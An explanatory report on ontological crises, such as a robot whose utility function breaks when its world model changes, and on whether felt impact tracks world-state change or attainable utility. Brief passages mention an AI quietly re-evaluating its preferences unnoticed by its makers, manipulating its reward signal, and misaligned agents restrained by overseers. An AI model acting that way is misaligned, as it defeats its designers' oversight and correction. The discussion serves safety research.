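# Ontological crises and human judgements of impact

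## What an ontological crisis is

An agent is in an ontological crisis when its ontology, its inventory of what the world consists of, has changed and its values are not yet defined in the new one. The agent can be a machine or a person. A familiar human example is a student who reads enough physics to conclude that everything is particles, and then cannot see how love or happiness could matter, since neither appears among the particles. The student's description of the world has changed, but nothing in the student's life has gone wrong. This report examines how such a change affects, and should affect, a person's sense of how much things matter.

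An ontology can be coarse or fine. A cook's ontology of a kitchen contains pans, onions and a hot stove, while a chemist in the same kitchen may think in terms of molecules, and neither of them need be mistaken. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. Here it always means the set of things itself.)

A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents how much an agent values them. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, illustrates the idea with ice cream: 8 for chocolate, 5 for vanilla, 0 for none. The numbers become useful once the agent has to choose under uncertainty. The expected utility of an act $A$, in the formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives, is

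$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ its utility. An even chance of chocolate or nothing comes to 4, so the agent prefers a certain vanilla at 5. A 70 per cent chance of chocolate comes to 5.6 and beats the vanilla.

A function's domain is the set of inputs for which it has a value. The domain in this example has three members, and lemon sorbet is not among them, so its utility is undefined. A utility of zero would rank the sorbet equal to having no ice cream, whereas an undefined utility doesn't rank it at all. People in an ontological crisis often confuse the two. They go from "I cannot see how love fits into physics" to "love is worth nothing", although the second claim needs its own argument.

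### The robot that collected spare change

Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* is dated 18 December 2012 on GreaterWrong (2012), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. Dai, a computer engineer with a long interest in moral philosophy, begins with a robot whose job is to find loose change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world treats everyday objects as basic, and combines something like high-school physics with a rudimentary psychology for the people and pets. This model is good enough for the job, and the robot's goals are a utility function over the model's states. Then a prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function is not defined for the new model's states, so it throws a domain error and the robot's control program crashes.

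A robot of this kind estimates the present state of the world from its sensors and predicts the state that would follow each available action, such as reaching under the sofa. Its utility function assigns each predicted state a number, and the robot takes the action with the highest one. After the upgrade, the robot can still estimate and predict, and in principle does both better, because particle physics is the more accurate theory. But the predicted states are now vast lists of particles with positions and velocities, while the utility function takes as input a list of macroscopic objects with properties such as shape and colour. If $O_0$ is the old set of states and $O_1$ the new one, the utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ is not defined on states in $O_1$, so the robot cannot score the predicted states or choose an action.

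The coins have not moved, and the code for the robot's goal has not changed. But the prankster supplied only the physics, without a rule for which clumps of metal atoms count as coins. A person who knew that rule could repair the robot by writing it down.

If a general artificial intelligence crashes because it can no longer make sense of the world, the failure is fairly harmless. The LessWrong wiki entry on ontological crises describes two more dangerous possibilities. After its model changes, the system might keep acting on its old preferences, or it might re-evaluate them in a way its makers don't notice.

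### Where the term comes from

Dai took the phrase from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a short technical paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI-safety organisation. In the problem it describes, a programmer specifies an agent's goal by hand, assigning a utility to each state, and so has to understand the ontology those states belong to. But an agent that can never revise its ontology will not be very capable, so the programmer also wants it to learn a better one, possibly one that no human designed. Once it does, the hand-written goal may refer to things that the agent's model no longer contains.

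De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility does too. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may contain no reference to them at all. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* concerns a related puzzle, which is how to tell an AI what a carbon atom is when nobody can be sure what protons ultimately consist of.

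Defining utility over the agent's perceptions might avoid the difficulty, since the set of possible perceptions stays fixed when theories change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. The objection applies fairly well to people too, since a parent wants a child to be safe and not just to receive convincing phone calls saying so.

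De Blanc proposes a translation map, a rule that matches states of the new ontology to states of the old one so that the old values can apply. He presents this solution as ad hoc and invites others to work on the problem. Near the end of the paper, he remarks that people face ontological crises too, and that researchers should find out what cognitive algorithms they use to get through them.

### Self, Other People and Dumb Matter

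Dai's essay takes up that remark. It describes people's everyday models as having three kinds of basic entity: Self, Other People, and various sorts of Dumb Matter. The world does not divide cleanly into these, but human values seem to be defined in terms of models that do. For example, in an everyday model, the amount of pain someone feels is like a label attached to that person, but a complete list of particles has no such label. Similarly, a human can be selfish by treating the item marked "Self" differently from everything else in the model, whereas a machine whose model contained only particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was.

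The human utility function is an idealisation, and Dai presents it with that caveat. Experiments can expose people whose preferences run in a circle, and no assignment of numbers can represent such preferences. In a later essay, *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* (2019), Dai points out that even where the idealisation works, our apparent utility function is only partly defined within its original ontology. For example, we may not know how bad a harm would be if it befell an astronomically large number of people. An undefined value is therefore not in itself proof of an ontological crisis. In a crisis, the value was defined until a revision of the ontology made it undefined.

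One objection is that people do not behave like the robot, since most of us learn at school that apples consist of atoms and go on eating them. Dai's explanation is that nobody really carries out the upgrade. People keep their old ontology and values, and add some rules for using physics in limited circumstances. A nurse can work out a dose from a drug's chemistry and still think of the patient as a person in pain, without deciding which movements of particles constitute the pain. Dai considers this approach rather clever, but doubts that it will work in a future where some people exist in many copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. People could then no longer use the everyday model to work out how many people there were, or which of them they were themselves.

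If that explanation is right, people may accept atoms calmly either because human values can survive the move to a new ontology or because few people have ever made the move. Their calm is therefore weaker evidence that human values can survive the move than it looks.

### The sock and the ghost

"Love is just chemistry" can mean that love exists and consists in chemical processes, or that there is no love and only chemistry is real. Reductionism here means the view that a thing exists but consists in lower-level things. Eliminativism is the view that a supposed thing does not exist at all.

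A sock is threads woven together in a certain shape, and learning this doesn't make the sock any less real. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example of reductionism in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* (2016) because anyone can see the mistake in saying that you are not really wearing socks, since there are only woven threads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* makes the same point about the mind. If thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. The entry cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who wrote that a thing that reduces to another does not exist "over and above" it.

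Ghosts are a different case. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, then no arrangement of threads or particles is a ghost, and this person's concern does not refer to anything real. Similarly, chemists once explained burning by a substance they named phlogiston. When the oxygen theory replaced that account, they dropped phlogiston rather than concluding that it consists in oxygen.

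Some philosophers count elimination as a kind of reduction, which the encyclopedia treats as a choice of terminology. The distinction matters here because the two have such different consequences for a person's values. A person can also be a reductionist about one thing and an eliminativist about another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, someone who reduces the mind to matter is an eliminativist about the immaterial soul. Much of the disagreement about love, pain and the self is over whether they are more like the sock, which is reduced, or the ghost, which is eliminated.

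The distinction helps with a dispute about whether losing faith in God is an ontological crisis. LessWrong's entry gives it as a clear human example. Dai doubts that it is one, or at least that it is a severe one, because an ontology of Gods, Self, Other People and Dumb Matter changes very little when the number of Gods drops to zero. Particle physics, by contrast, replaces every item. That seems correct as a comparison of ontologies, but severity must also depend on how much a person's values relied on the missing item. Someone who thought that goodness was simply whatever God wants loses only one item from their ontology, but also loses the definition that gave everything else its worth.

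### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A judgement of impact is a person's sense of how big a deal an event is, and it differs from person to person. In *Deducing Impact* (2019), the AI researcher Alex Turner gives the example of a traffic jam, which is a big deal to commuters who are running late but matters little to anyone else.

Suppose Anna loves her brother, who is about to emigrate, and she comes to accept that love is brain activity. Whether his leaving still feels like as big a deal to her as it would have before is a question of fact about Anna. An observer could make progress on it by asking her or watching what she does.

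Whether it *ought* to feel as big is a separate question. Her feelings might survive only because she does not think about neurons at the airport, in which case their survival would be little evidence that they are appropriate. The neuroscience does not settle the question either. Arbital's essay makes this argument with heat, imagining people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that it is the disordered motion of particles. If one of them despairs that there is really no such thing as heat, this sounds like a report of the discovery. But it also assumes that heat is worth caring about only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe, which is a claim about value and not something physicists have discovered.

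Anna's values may carry over to her new ontology in more than one way. Her love could be the surge of feeling when her brother telephones, or the standing disposition that she has even while she sleeps. So far the two have gone together, so she has never had to choose between them. She would have to choose if a drug removed the surges and left the disposition alone, and her old concept of love may not determine which one counts as love.

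Yudkowsky holds that people should by default keep valuing what they valued before, but accepts that more than one outcome is stable. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth and an agent that cares about disordered kinetic energy are each consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so a confused person cannot choose between them on consistency alone. Dai finds the lack of a single principled route more troubling. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morals, but evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal, so there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy them. Dai concludes that nihilism should be taken more seriously than it usually is.

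Writing as TurnTrout (2019), Turner asked in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* what happens to feelings of impact during an ontological crisis. Turner meant this as a question of fact, and told a reader that the theory behind it was descriptive and concerned why people find things impactful. Once the spare-change robot's utility function has failed, it can't tell a disaster from a trifle because it can no longer score either. A person in a crisis still hears about burst pipes, pay rises and deaths, and the question is whether these events feel as big as before, feel smaller, or leave the person no longer knowing how big they are.

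## Two accounts of why an event feels like a big deal

Someone who has just taken up particle physics may or may not have reason to feel that a burst pipe matters less, depending on what the feeling tracked before. On the state-based account, a judgement of impact tracks how much the state of the world has changed. On the attainable-utility account, it tracks how much the event has changed the person's ability to get what they want. The accounts disagree only in unusual cases, and a burst pipe is a big deal on both because it soaks the carpet and disrupts the person's weekend plans.

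The state-based account is the more obvious one. Turner held a version of it before rejecting it, and concedes, writing as TurnTrout, that nobody had proposed it as an explanation of human feelings. Its variants come from AI safety, where researchers wanted a machine that would do its job without otherwise disturbing the world, and so needed a way to measure disturbance.

### Measuring change in the world

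A measure of change needs a baseline to compare the actual world with. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews several baselines for an AI system, including the world as it was when the system started and the world as it would have been if the system had never acted. For human judgements, the natural baseline is what the person expected. In Turner's example, people who had grown up expecting the sun to explode in a supernova would find it a very big deal to learn that it won't, while people who had always assumed the sun would stay as it is would find the same fact unremarkable. Both accounts have to allow for this effect of expectations.

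The measure also needs a rule for how far the actual world is from the baseline, and the state-based variants use different rules. One rule is to add up how far every particle has moved. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) explain that this is unworkable as it stands, because everything that anyone does or fails to do leaves particles in different places, and the differences compound with time. Yet it hardly matters if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been.

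Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that measures impact by summing the expected movements of all atoms, and then learns that there are no atoms, only quarks. It now has nothing to sum, so the total is 0 whatever happens. Unlike the spare-change robot, which crashed, this AI would keep running and would assign zero impact even to the demolition of a city.

A different rule is to count the objects that have turned into something else, which is roughly the view that Turner gave up. A vase that becomes a heap of shards counts as one change. Turner later found it easy to list events that this count misses, such as losing your keys, failing a critical exam or having your heart broken. These can be among the worst events of a person's year, even though no object has to turn into something else.

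Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by an enormous number of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI has low impact if the probabilities of the variables' values are about the same as they would be if it had never been switched on. But someone has to choose the variables, and picking large, visible things isn't enough. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits shift significantly over a billion years. Killing every human being would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. People consider the killing a far bigger deal because they care far more about human lives than about orbits, and a list of large objects doesn't include that information.

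### A vase and a gust of air

A small calculation shows how much state-based scores depend on the ontology. Suppose that a one-kilogram vase falls off a shelf and breaks. On another day, a gust through the window stirs all 50 cubic metres of air in the room. In an ontology of household objects, the fall changes one object, from a vase to a heap of shards, and the gust changes none, so the broken vase is the bigger deal.

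Counting molecules reverses the ranking, although the events themselves are unchanged. A cubic metre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ molecules, so the gust moves about $1.25 \times 10^{27}$. A kilogram of silica, a fair stand-in for a ceramic vase, contains about $10^{25}$ units of silicon dioxide, which are of molecular size but form a continuous network rather than separate molecules. The gust therefore moves more than a hundred times as many as the fall does.

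This count is also more favourable to the state-based account than a full count would be, because it includes only the molecules that each event moves directly. Falling shards also push air, and collisions between molecules soon spread the disturbance. A little later, almost every molecule in the room would be somewhere it would not otherwise have been, whether the cause was the vase, the gust or a cough. So in the finer ontology, the ranking reverses if we count only the molecules moved directly and disappears if we count them all.

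Someone who judged impact in this way and then learned chemistry should find broken crockery trivial next to a draught, but chemists don't seem to. A defender of the state-based account could reply that the feeling always depends on the household ontology, whatever the person has learned since. Turner's next cases, the cash bonus and the crisis over love, are relevant to that reply.

### Attainable utility

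On the attainable-utility account, the score depends on whose judgement it is. Turner presents the idea mostly in words and drawings: people judge how big a deal something is by asking how it changes their ability to get what they want. As a formula, a person's attainable utility is

$$AU(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi(s)} \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid s, \pi\,].$$

Here $s$ is the person's position, including their location, resources and beliefs. A plan $\pi$ is a rule for what to do in each situation that may come up, and $\Pi(s)$ is the set of plans open to the person from $s$. $U$ is their utility function, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid s, \pi]$ is the expected utility of following plan $\pi$ from position $s$. The operator $\max$ means the highest of these expected utilities.

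Suppose an event $e$ takes the person from position $s_{\text{before}}$ to position $s_{\text{after}}$. Its impact is

$$I(e) = AU(s_{\text{after}}) - AU(s_{\text{before}}).$$

The number is negative if the event is a setback and positive if it is good fortune. The number's absolute value is how big a deal the event is.

Suppose the vase belongs to Maria, who plans to give it to her sister as a wedding present. She values that outcome at 10. She could also give a set of spoons, which she values at 7, or a cheque, which she values at 5. Her attainable utility is 10, the value of her best plan. When the vase breaks, her best remaining plan is to give the spoons, so the impact is $7 - 10 = -3$. The gust changes none of the three plans, so its impact is 0.

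| Event | Objects changed | Molecules moved directly | Change in Maria's attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase breaks | 1 | about $10^{25}$ | −3 |
| A gust stirs the room | 0 | about $10^{27}$ | 0 |

The last column would stay the same if Maria took a degree in chemistry, as long as she could still tell which silica was her vase. Turner says in a note that an ontology cannot be so crude that everything is a single state, but any ontology is enough if the person can represent in it what they care about.

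The scores also respond to things that neither count picks up. If a shop across the road gave away identical vases, and Maria did not mind which one her sister got, the breakage would cost her almost nothing. If the spoons sold out while the vase was still whole, her attainable utility would stay at 10, but a later breakage would cost her 5 instead of 3. And a gust that blew her only invitation, with the address on it, into a river could be the worst event of the week. (The numbers allow comparisons between events for one person only. Doubling all of Maria's utilities would double every impact without changing any of her choices, so her −3 cannot be set beside someone else's.)

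The formula assumes that people follow the best plan open to them, which they rarely do. Someone who could in theory train every morning and win a marathon, but knows they won't, does not feel robbed of a medal when the running track closes. TurnTrout (2019) accepts this point in *The Gears of Impact*. The maximum in the formula corresponds to the optimal value function, $V^*(s)$, in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The quantity people feel seems closer to a forecast based on what they expect themselves to do.

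On that reading, felt impact corresponds to the temporal-difference error, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Here $V(s)$ is the agent's forecast of future reward from its old position $s$, $V(s')$ is the forecast from its new position $s'$, $r$ is the reward it received in between, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If everything goes as forecast, the error is zero, which fits the supernova example. Turner leaves open how people form reasonable beliefs about their own future choices, since no one knows how to formalise that reasoning.

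### Pebbles, obsidian and an asteroid

Turner's favourite illustration is a race of alien robots, the Pebblehoarders, who care about collections of pebbles. One day all their pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which every Pebblehoarder knows are worthless. A hoarder who doesn't know how to make more pebbles has lost everything that mattered to it. A human visitor would mainly worry about how the disaster would affect relations between the two species. Even among the hoarders, the loss of a distant colony's pebbles is bad for those who value the total number of collections, but not for those who value only their own.

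An asteroid striking the Earth is a catastrophe for the humans who live there, and also for a visiting Pebblehoarder, who can't hoard pebbles if the impact kills it. Turner divides impact into value impact, which is particular to agents with similar values, and objective impact, which affects agents in general. In the formula, we can hold the two positions fixed and vary the utility function $U$. The event has value impact if attainable utility changes for only a few choices of $U$, and objective impact if it changes for nearly all of them.

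"Objective" here means that the impact does not depend on the agent's goals. It can still depend on where the agent is, so a Pebblehoarder on Pebblia can ignore the asteroid. Money's objective impact also depends on location, because money helps with almost any goal but only where people accept it. Many events combine the two kinds of impact. A promotion might matter to someone both because they care about the new position and because the extra pay is useful for many things. An agent that thought every outcome equally good would be an exception, because nothing could raise or lower its attainable utility, but Turner sets such agents aside as contrived. Turner does not draw an exact line between the two kinds of impact, expecting most natural events to affect either a very small or a very large share of possible agents.

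The pebbles count against the state-based account. A state-based score compares the world before and after an event, so the change to obsidian should get the same score for a human as for a hoarder. But the hoarder is desolate, while the human is only mildly concerned about diplomacy.

### Stars out of reach

In the opposite case, a huge change matters to nobody. TurnTrout imagines something jumbling stars that we can never reach. The change of state is vast, but it makes no difference to anything we want or could do. In a comment on the essay, Kaj Sotala gives a similar example with a pile of money. If the money is on the moon, its owner already can't reach it, so moving it much further away, to Alpha Centauri, makes the owner no poorer.

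Ricardo Meneghin, another commenter, doubts that the jumbling is a huge change. It looks huge only to someone who compares complete physical descriptions of the universe, which no agent does. Any useful agent will have an internal representation of the world that largely leaves out the air the agent displaces while moving. If humans matter to the agent's goals, the representation will give them a lot of weight. Meneghin concludes that distance in this representation would be a good measure of impact and would require no extra work.

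This seems right about the star example, which refutes only state-based measures that use a very fine ontology. It also answers the pebble argument, because a human and a hoarder may represent the same two states differently. But the weights in Meneghin's representation come from the agent's goals. Turner anticipates a proposal of this kind, in which impact is our ability to reach various states of the world, weighted by how much we care about them. Turner replies that this is a more complicated version of the attainable-utility account.

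The weights must also depend on more than which objects matter. Maria can still use her house key if it slides ten centimetres along a shelf, but if it slides ten centimetres and drops down a drain, she can't get into her house. A representation that made the second movement large and the first one small would have to reflect whether she could still use the key, which is a fact about what she can attain. People may well have such representations. Sotala suggests that we form concepts like "money within reach" precisely because everything they cover is similarly useful to us. If so, the two accounts will agree for a person whose concepts fit their goals, and the way to tell the accounts apart is to change the person's concepts and see whether their judgements change too.

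### News about the past

Some news is about events that nobody can now affect. Suppose a woman's father died in hospital years ago, and she has always been 90 per cent sure that he died without pain. Then an old letter from a nurse shows that he suffered badly. The letter doesn't change what she can do, but it would be strange to tell her that it is not a big deal.

Under the attainable-utility account, the impact depends on whether her utility function covers the past as well as the future. Suppose it covers both, and that a painless death for her father adds 10 and a painful one adds nothing. Suppose also that the best plan for the rest of her life has an expected utility of 50. Before the letter, her attainable utility is $50 + 0.9 \times 10 = 59$. After it, her attainable utility is 50, so the impact is −9. Every plan loses the same 9 points, so the best plan is still the best. If her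 utility function covers only the future, her attainable utility is 50 both before and after the letter, and the impact is 0.

The first version gives the more believable answer, but it somewhat weakens the account. The account's summary in ordinary words ties impact to a person's ability to get what they want, and the daughter's abilities haven't changed. Only the formula covers what has changed, which is how good things can turn out to be by her standards. Similarly, a person who cared how the distant stars were arranged would suffer an impact when they were jumbled, without losing any power to do anything about it.

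A reader of Turner's imagined a planet of aliens, long ago, whose joys and sufferings exactly balanced, and said that news of its destruction would still feel impactful. Turner answered that it would feel only like learning a new fact about the world. Turner says the same of a taxi driver who has no preference between destinations and learns where the passenger wants to go. The news changes the driver's plans without making anything better or worse. Both answers fit the formula, but they don't settle the daughter's case. The nurse's letter changes expected utility, whereas news of the planet's destruction doesn't, because the joys and sufferings there cancel out.

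### Why start from the feeling?

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, thought that analysing the English word "impact" looked like a detour. If the aim is to build AI systems with low impact, he suggested, one should begin with situations in which a system might do something undesirably drastic and look for what they have in common. Turner replied that starting with the word was mostly a way to make the idea easier to explain. In Turner's view, our intuitions about attainable utility are surprisingly clear and lead naturally to what we want from such a system, which is that it should have no incentive to wreck our ability to get what we want. Turner would have started elsewhere if those intuitions had been misleading. Turner added that people who argue over test cases without first agreeing on what they want tend to mix up several different concerns.

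Filan's objection has less force when the question is why people feel as they do, since the feeling is then what needs explaining. But it does highlight how thin the evidence for Turner's account is. Turner reached it by introspection on invented cases and tried the early essays on about twenty people, and some online commenters reported different reactions. A commenter called riceissa pointed out a further drawback for someone designing a machine. To work out how much an event matters to people, the machine would need a detailed understanding of their values and ontology, whereas a plain change of state looks easier to calculate.

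Researchers had by then found a partial way round this. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalised an agent for the average drop in how easily it could reach each possible state, compared with doing nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of auxiliary goals and penalised any change in how well the agent could pursue them. In small simulated grids, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough. This fits the idea of objective impact, since an event that disturbs many arbitrary goals will probably disturb the right one as well. However, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes, this method, called attainable utility preservation, protects the agent's own options. Those are not the same as its owner's. More recent work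 keeps parts of the idea. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version based on the agent's beliefs as one of five objectives for an AI that accepts correction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, and found that weak overseers could restrain a stronger, misaligned agent. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label the software tools that a language model can use by their effects. They class sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Training on data built from these labels raised one small model's success on familiar kinds of task from 53 to 99 per cent, but its caution with irreversible actions carried over only partly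 to tools it had not seen.

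## Two thought experiments about impact and changed ontology

TurnTrout uses two imagined cases to argue that felt impact does not depend on a household ontology or any other description of the world's state. In one, a person who has no idea what anything is made of receives a $20,000 bonus. In the other, someone reads a physics textbook and concludes that love cannot exist.

Turner gives the argument in a few captions to drawings. Written out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

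1. If judgements of impact depend directly on the state of the world, they depend on that state as some ontology describes it. This ontology either changes along with the person's beliefs about what the world consists of, or stays fixed.
2. If it changes, a person who is confused about what things consist of will also be confused about how big a deal events are.
3. A person with no idea what anything consists of would find a $20,000 bonus as big a deal as ever.
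4. So, from 2 and 3, the ontology does not change with the person's beliefs.
5. If the ontology stays fixed, an ontological crisis will leave judgements of impact as they were.
6. People in an ontological crisis become unsure what is a big deal.
7. So, from 5 and 6, the ontology does not stay fixed either, and judgements of impact do not depend directly on the state of the world.

The word "directly" matters because Turner accepts that something must be physically different for an event to feel impactful. Similarly, a calculator's output depends on the state of its circuits, even though the sum is not about circuits.

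The attainable-utility account fits both cases.

| | Bonus, with no idea what things consist of | Crisis over love |
|---|---|---|
| State-based account, changing ontology | Confused | Confused |
| State-based account, fixed ontology | Same as before | Same as before |
| Attainable-utility account | Same as before | Very uncertain |
| Turner's evidence | Same as before (imagined) | Unsure what was a big deal (remembered) |

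Turner needs both cases because each version of the state-based account gets one of them right. The conclusion follows from steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, of which 2, 5 and 6 are the weak points.

### A bonus without chemistry

Step 3, that the bonus would feel the same, is easy to imagine, and real cases also support it. Medieval merchants cared a great deal about profit and loss without knowing anything about molecules. Many people today don't know what a banknote is made of, but would be as pleased to get one as someone who does.

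But the changing version of the state-based account probably does not predict anything else. Turner asks readers to pretend that they have no idea what anything is made of but can still go about their day. Anyone who can do that still knows about wages, rent and shops. They have lost the bottom layer of their ontology but kept the layer they use to make plans. In that layer, the bonus still raises their bank balance by $20,000. They would lose the means of judging its impact only if they had measured impact in particles.

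A harder test would remove the layer that people use to plan. Turner discusses a similar case in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, the preceding essay in the series. The essay includes a maze whose goal becomes unreachable, and Turner remarks that this feels like a setback only to someone who understands the maze well enough to realise what happened. A reader replied that a player with no idea how the maze worked would never have expected to reach the goal, and so would lose nothing. Turner called the criticism fair and admitted leaving out the rule that the player can reach the goal at the start.

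The same reasoning applies to money. Someone who knew the chemistry of banknotes but had never heard of buying things would feel little about a bonus. This variation supports the attainable-utility account better than Turner's own does, because it changes what the person knows about getting things.

Money is also a convenient example for Turner because its composition so rarely matters to its owner. But a woman about to sell her grandmother's gold ring would find it a very big deal to learn that the ring is brass. The attainable-utility account handles this well, since she can no longer get the price she was counting on. Still, the bonus case doesn't generalise to every belief about what things consist of, because some of those beliefs affect what people can get. Ignorance about these should unsettle judgements of impact on either account.

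### The physics reader's crisis

The drawing for the other case shows a figure on a bench who is reading *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* and has decided that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner thinks people usually get over this by realising that valuable things can have parts, as the sock example illustrates. The attainable-utility account predicts that, until then, their feelings of impact will become "massively uncertain", because they don't know whether anything is worth attaining.

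The evidence for this is Turner's memory of an ontological crisis two years before writing the essay. Turner recalls being unsure what was a big deal, and finding that impact went back to normal when the crisis ended. This is only one person's recollection, and it supports that person's own theory. Turner calls the memory vivid, but vivid memories of past feelings can be wrong. Turner also doesn't mention any particular event whose importance was in doubt, so it is hard to say how far the confusion went.

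Low mood could explain a good deal of this. A reader of Dai's essay described a similar episode. After they stopped believing that the universe has a meaning, they were depressed for about two weeks and saw no point in existing. Depression can make good news feel flat, whatever a person believes about physics. A sense of unreality, in which the world seems distant or staged, might do the same to bad news. Either could follow from alarming thoughts about particles, or could come first and make those thoughts more persuasive.

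The explanations make different predictions. Someone who doubts only that love exists should be unsure how much a brother's emigration matters but quite sure how much a toothache does. Low mood would affect the two judgements more evenly. It would also tend to make events feel small, whereas Turner remembers being *unsure* how big they were. This somewhat favours Turner's explanation, but the distinction is subtle and the evidence for it is a memory told in three short sentences.

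On the attainable-utility account, low mood can also change how impactful something feels without an ontological crisis. In the comments on the earlier essay, Turner imagined permanently losing the capacity to enjoy things, and then losing the motivation to pursue them. Losing enjoyment seemed terrible but not the worst thing possible, because Turner cares about more than enjoyment. Losing motivation seemed more like losing the ability to plan and carry things out, so good outcomes would still be good but less likely. A depressed person who expects to leave a bonus in the bank therefore gains less from it, even though their ontology and values have not changed. So even if Turner is right about what impact is, the remembered confusion may have had nothing to do with ontology.

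### Weighting changes by their value

A state-based account can predict both of Turner's results if it takes account of how much the person values each change. Suppose that a person describes the world by features $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, such as their bank balance and whether their brother lives nearby, and gives each feature a weight $w_i$ for how much a unit of it is worth. The impact of an event $e$ is then

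$$I_w(e) = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl(x_i^{\text{after}} - x_i^{\text{before}}\bigr).$$

Ignorance of chemistry changes neither the bank balance nor the weight a person gives it, so the bonus feels the same. In the crisis over love, the list of features can stay the same while the person no longer knows how much weight to give the brother. The impact of his emigration then becomes uncertain even though the ontology has not changed. Step 5 of the argument is therefore false for this version of the account.

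Turner regards any such version as a needlessly complicated form of the attainable-utility account. This answer is weak because the two thought experiments don't show that felt impact depends on what people can attain. Each compares two states of mind in which the person has the same options. The bonus buys as much for someone ignorant of chemistry as for anyone else, and the physics reader can still phone the brother. The experiments therefore suggest that values affect felt impact, but leave open whether ability does too. The cases of the key that falls down a drain and the pile of money on the moon are better evidence about ability.

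Turner's main claim is that an event is no big deal unless it affects getting what one wants. One reader struggled to see how this could be anything but a tautology. Turner agreed that it is one, but said it was worth stating because almost all earlier writing on impact had left out that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. It is therefore also unclear how much any thought experiment could support the claim, since a tautology doesn't depend on evidence.

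The prediction about crises could be false, since people might come through one with their sense of what matters undisturbed. When readers felt differently about the examples, Turner answered that they might have a different emotion in mind, and that anyone looking for edge cases would probably find some. This is reasonable, because people can't inspect each other's feelings, but the same answer would let Turner dismiss anyone who had a crisis and stayed sure about what was a big deal. A fair test would require specifying in advance what behaviour counts as confusion, such as hesitating over whether to answer a call from the hospital.

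### Physics as a patch

Dai suggests that people never really switch ontologies and only patch their everyday model with some physics. This readily explains the bonus example, because the everyday model contains money and doesn't need to specify what money consists of.

It also explains why so few physics students have a crisis, which Turner's second case makes puzzling. Turner suggests that people realise valuable things can have parts and get over it. This implies that they encounter a problem and solve it, but if Dai is right, most of them never encounter the problem.

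Dai's explanation is less complete for the minority who do have a crisis, since their everyday model should still be working. The crisis may affect their considered opinions but not their immediate reactions. For example, a student may sincerely say that nothing matters and still run for the train. On this reading, the uncertainty Turner remembers was about what to *think* was a big deal, while a fixed everyday ontology kept producing the feelings. The state-based account with a fixed ontology would then be correct about feelings, and step 6 of Turner's argument would be false in the sense the argument needs.

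So Dai's proposal better explains why people usually stay calm, and may also explain the crises. But it is about which ontology people use, whereas Turner's is about what they calculate with it. People could judge impact by attainable utility within an everyday model that physics never replaced. The two proposals make different predictions about when people in a crisis feel confused. If their everyday model is intact, the confusion should come when they think about particles and fade when they are busy with something else. If they have lost track of what they value, as Turner supposes, the confusion should persist during everyday activities such as shopping.

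### Are concepts lost or translated?

A commenter called jollybard objected that Turner had misunderstood ontology. When people change their ontology, jollybard wrote, concepts like "cat" and "vase" "just get translated" rather than becoming meaningless. Because an ontological change always comes with a translation, jollybard argued, the state of the world stays well defined. Turner replied that the translation of such concepts was a big part of the essay's point. Their views were closer than the exchange suggests, since jollybard also thought that impact was not very important unless one defined it as a change in utility, which is nearly what Turner had done.

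An ontology can change without a translation, so the stronger claim that this never happens is wrong. The prankster gave the spare-change robot a new physics but no rule for finding coins in it. People may be in the same position for a while, knowing that love must be something in the brain but having no idea what. Some concepts, such as phlogiston, never get a translation. And a translation good enough for describing the world may not be good enough for valuing it, as Anna would find if she had to choose between her surges of feeling and her standing disposition.

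In a comment on Turner's essay, Sotala gave a different reason for thinking that people have something to rely on in a crisis. Sotala proposed that they can build a new ontology by working out how to reason in the new terms to best fulfil their values. Turner liked the idea but could not see how it would work, because it seemed to require asking whether a new view of the world would lead to fulfilment when the person's core values appeared to be undefined. Turner agreed that the rest could follow once the core values were back.

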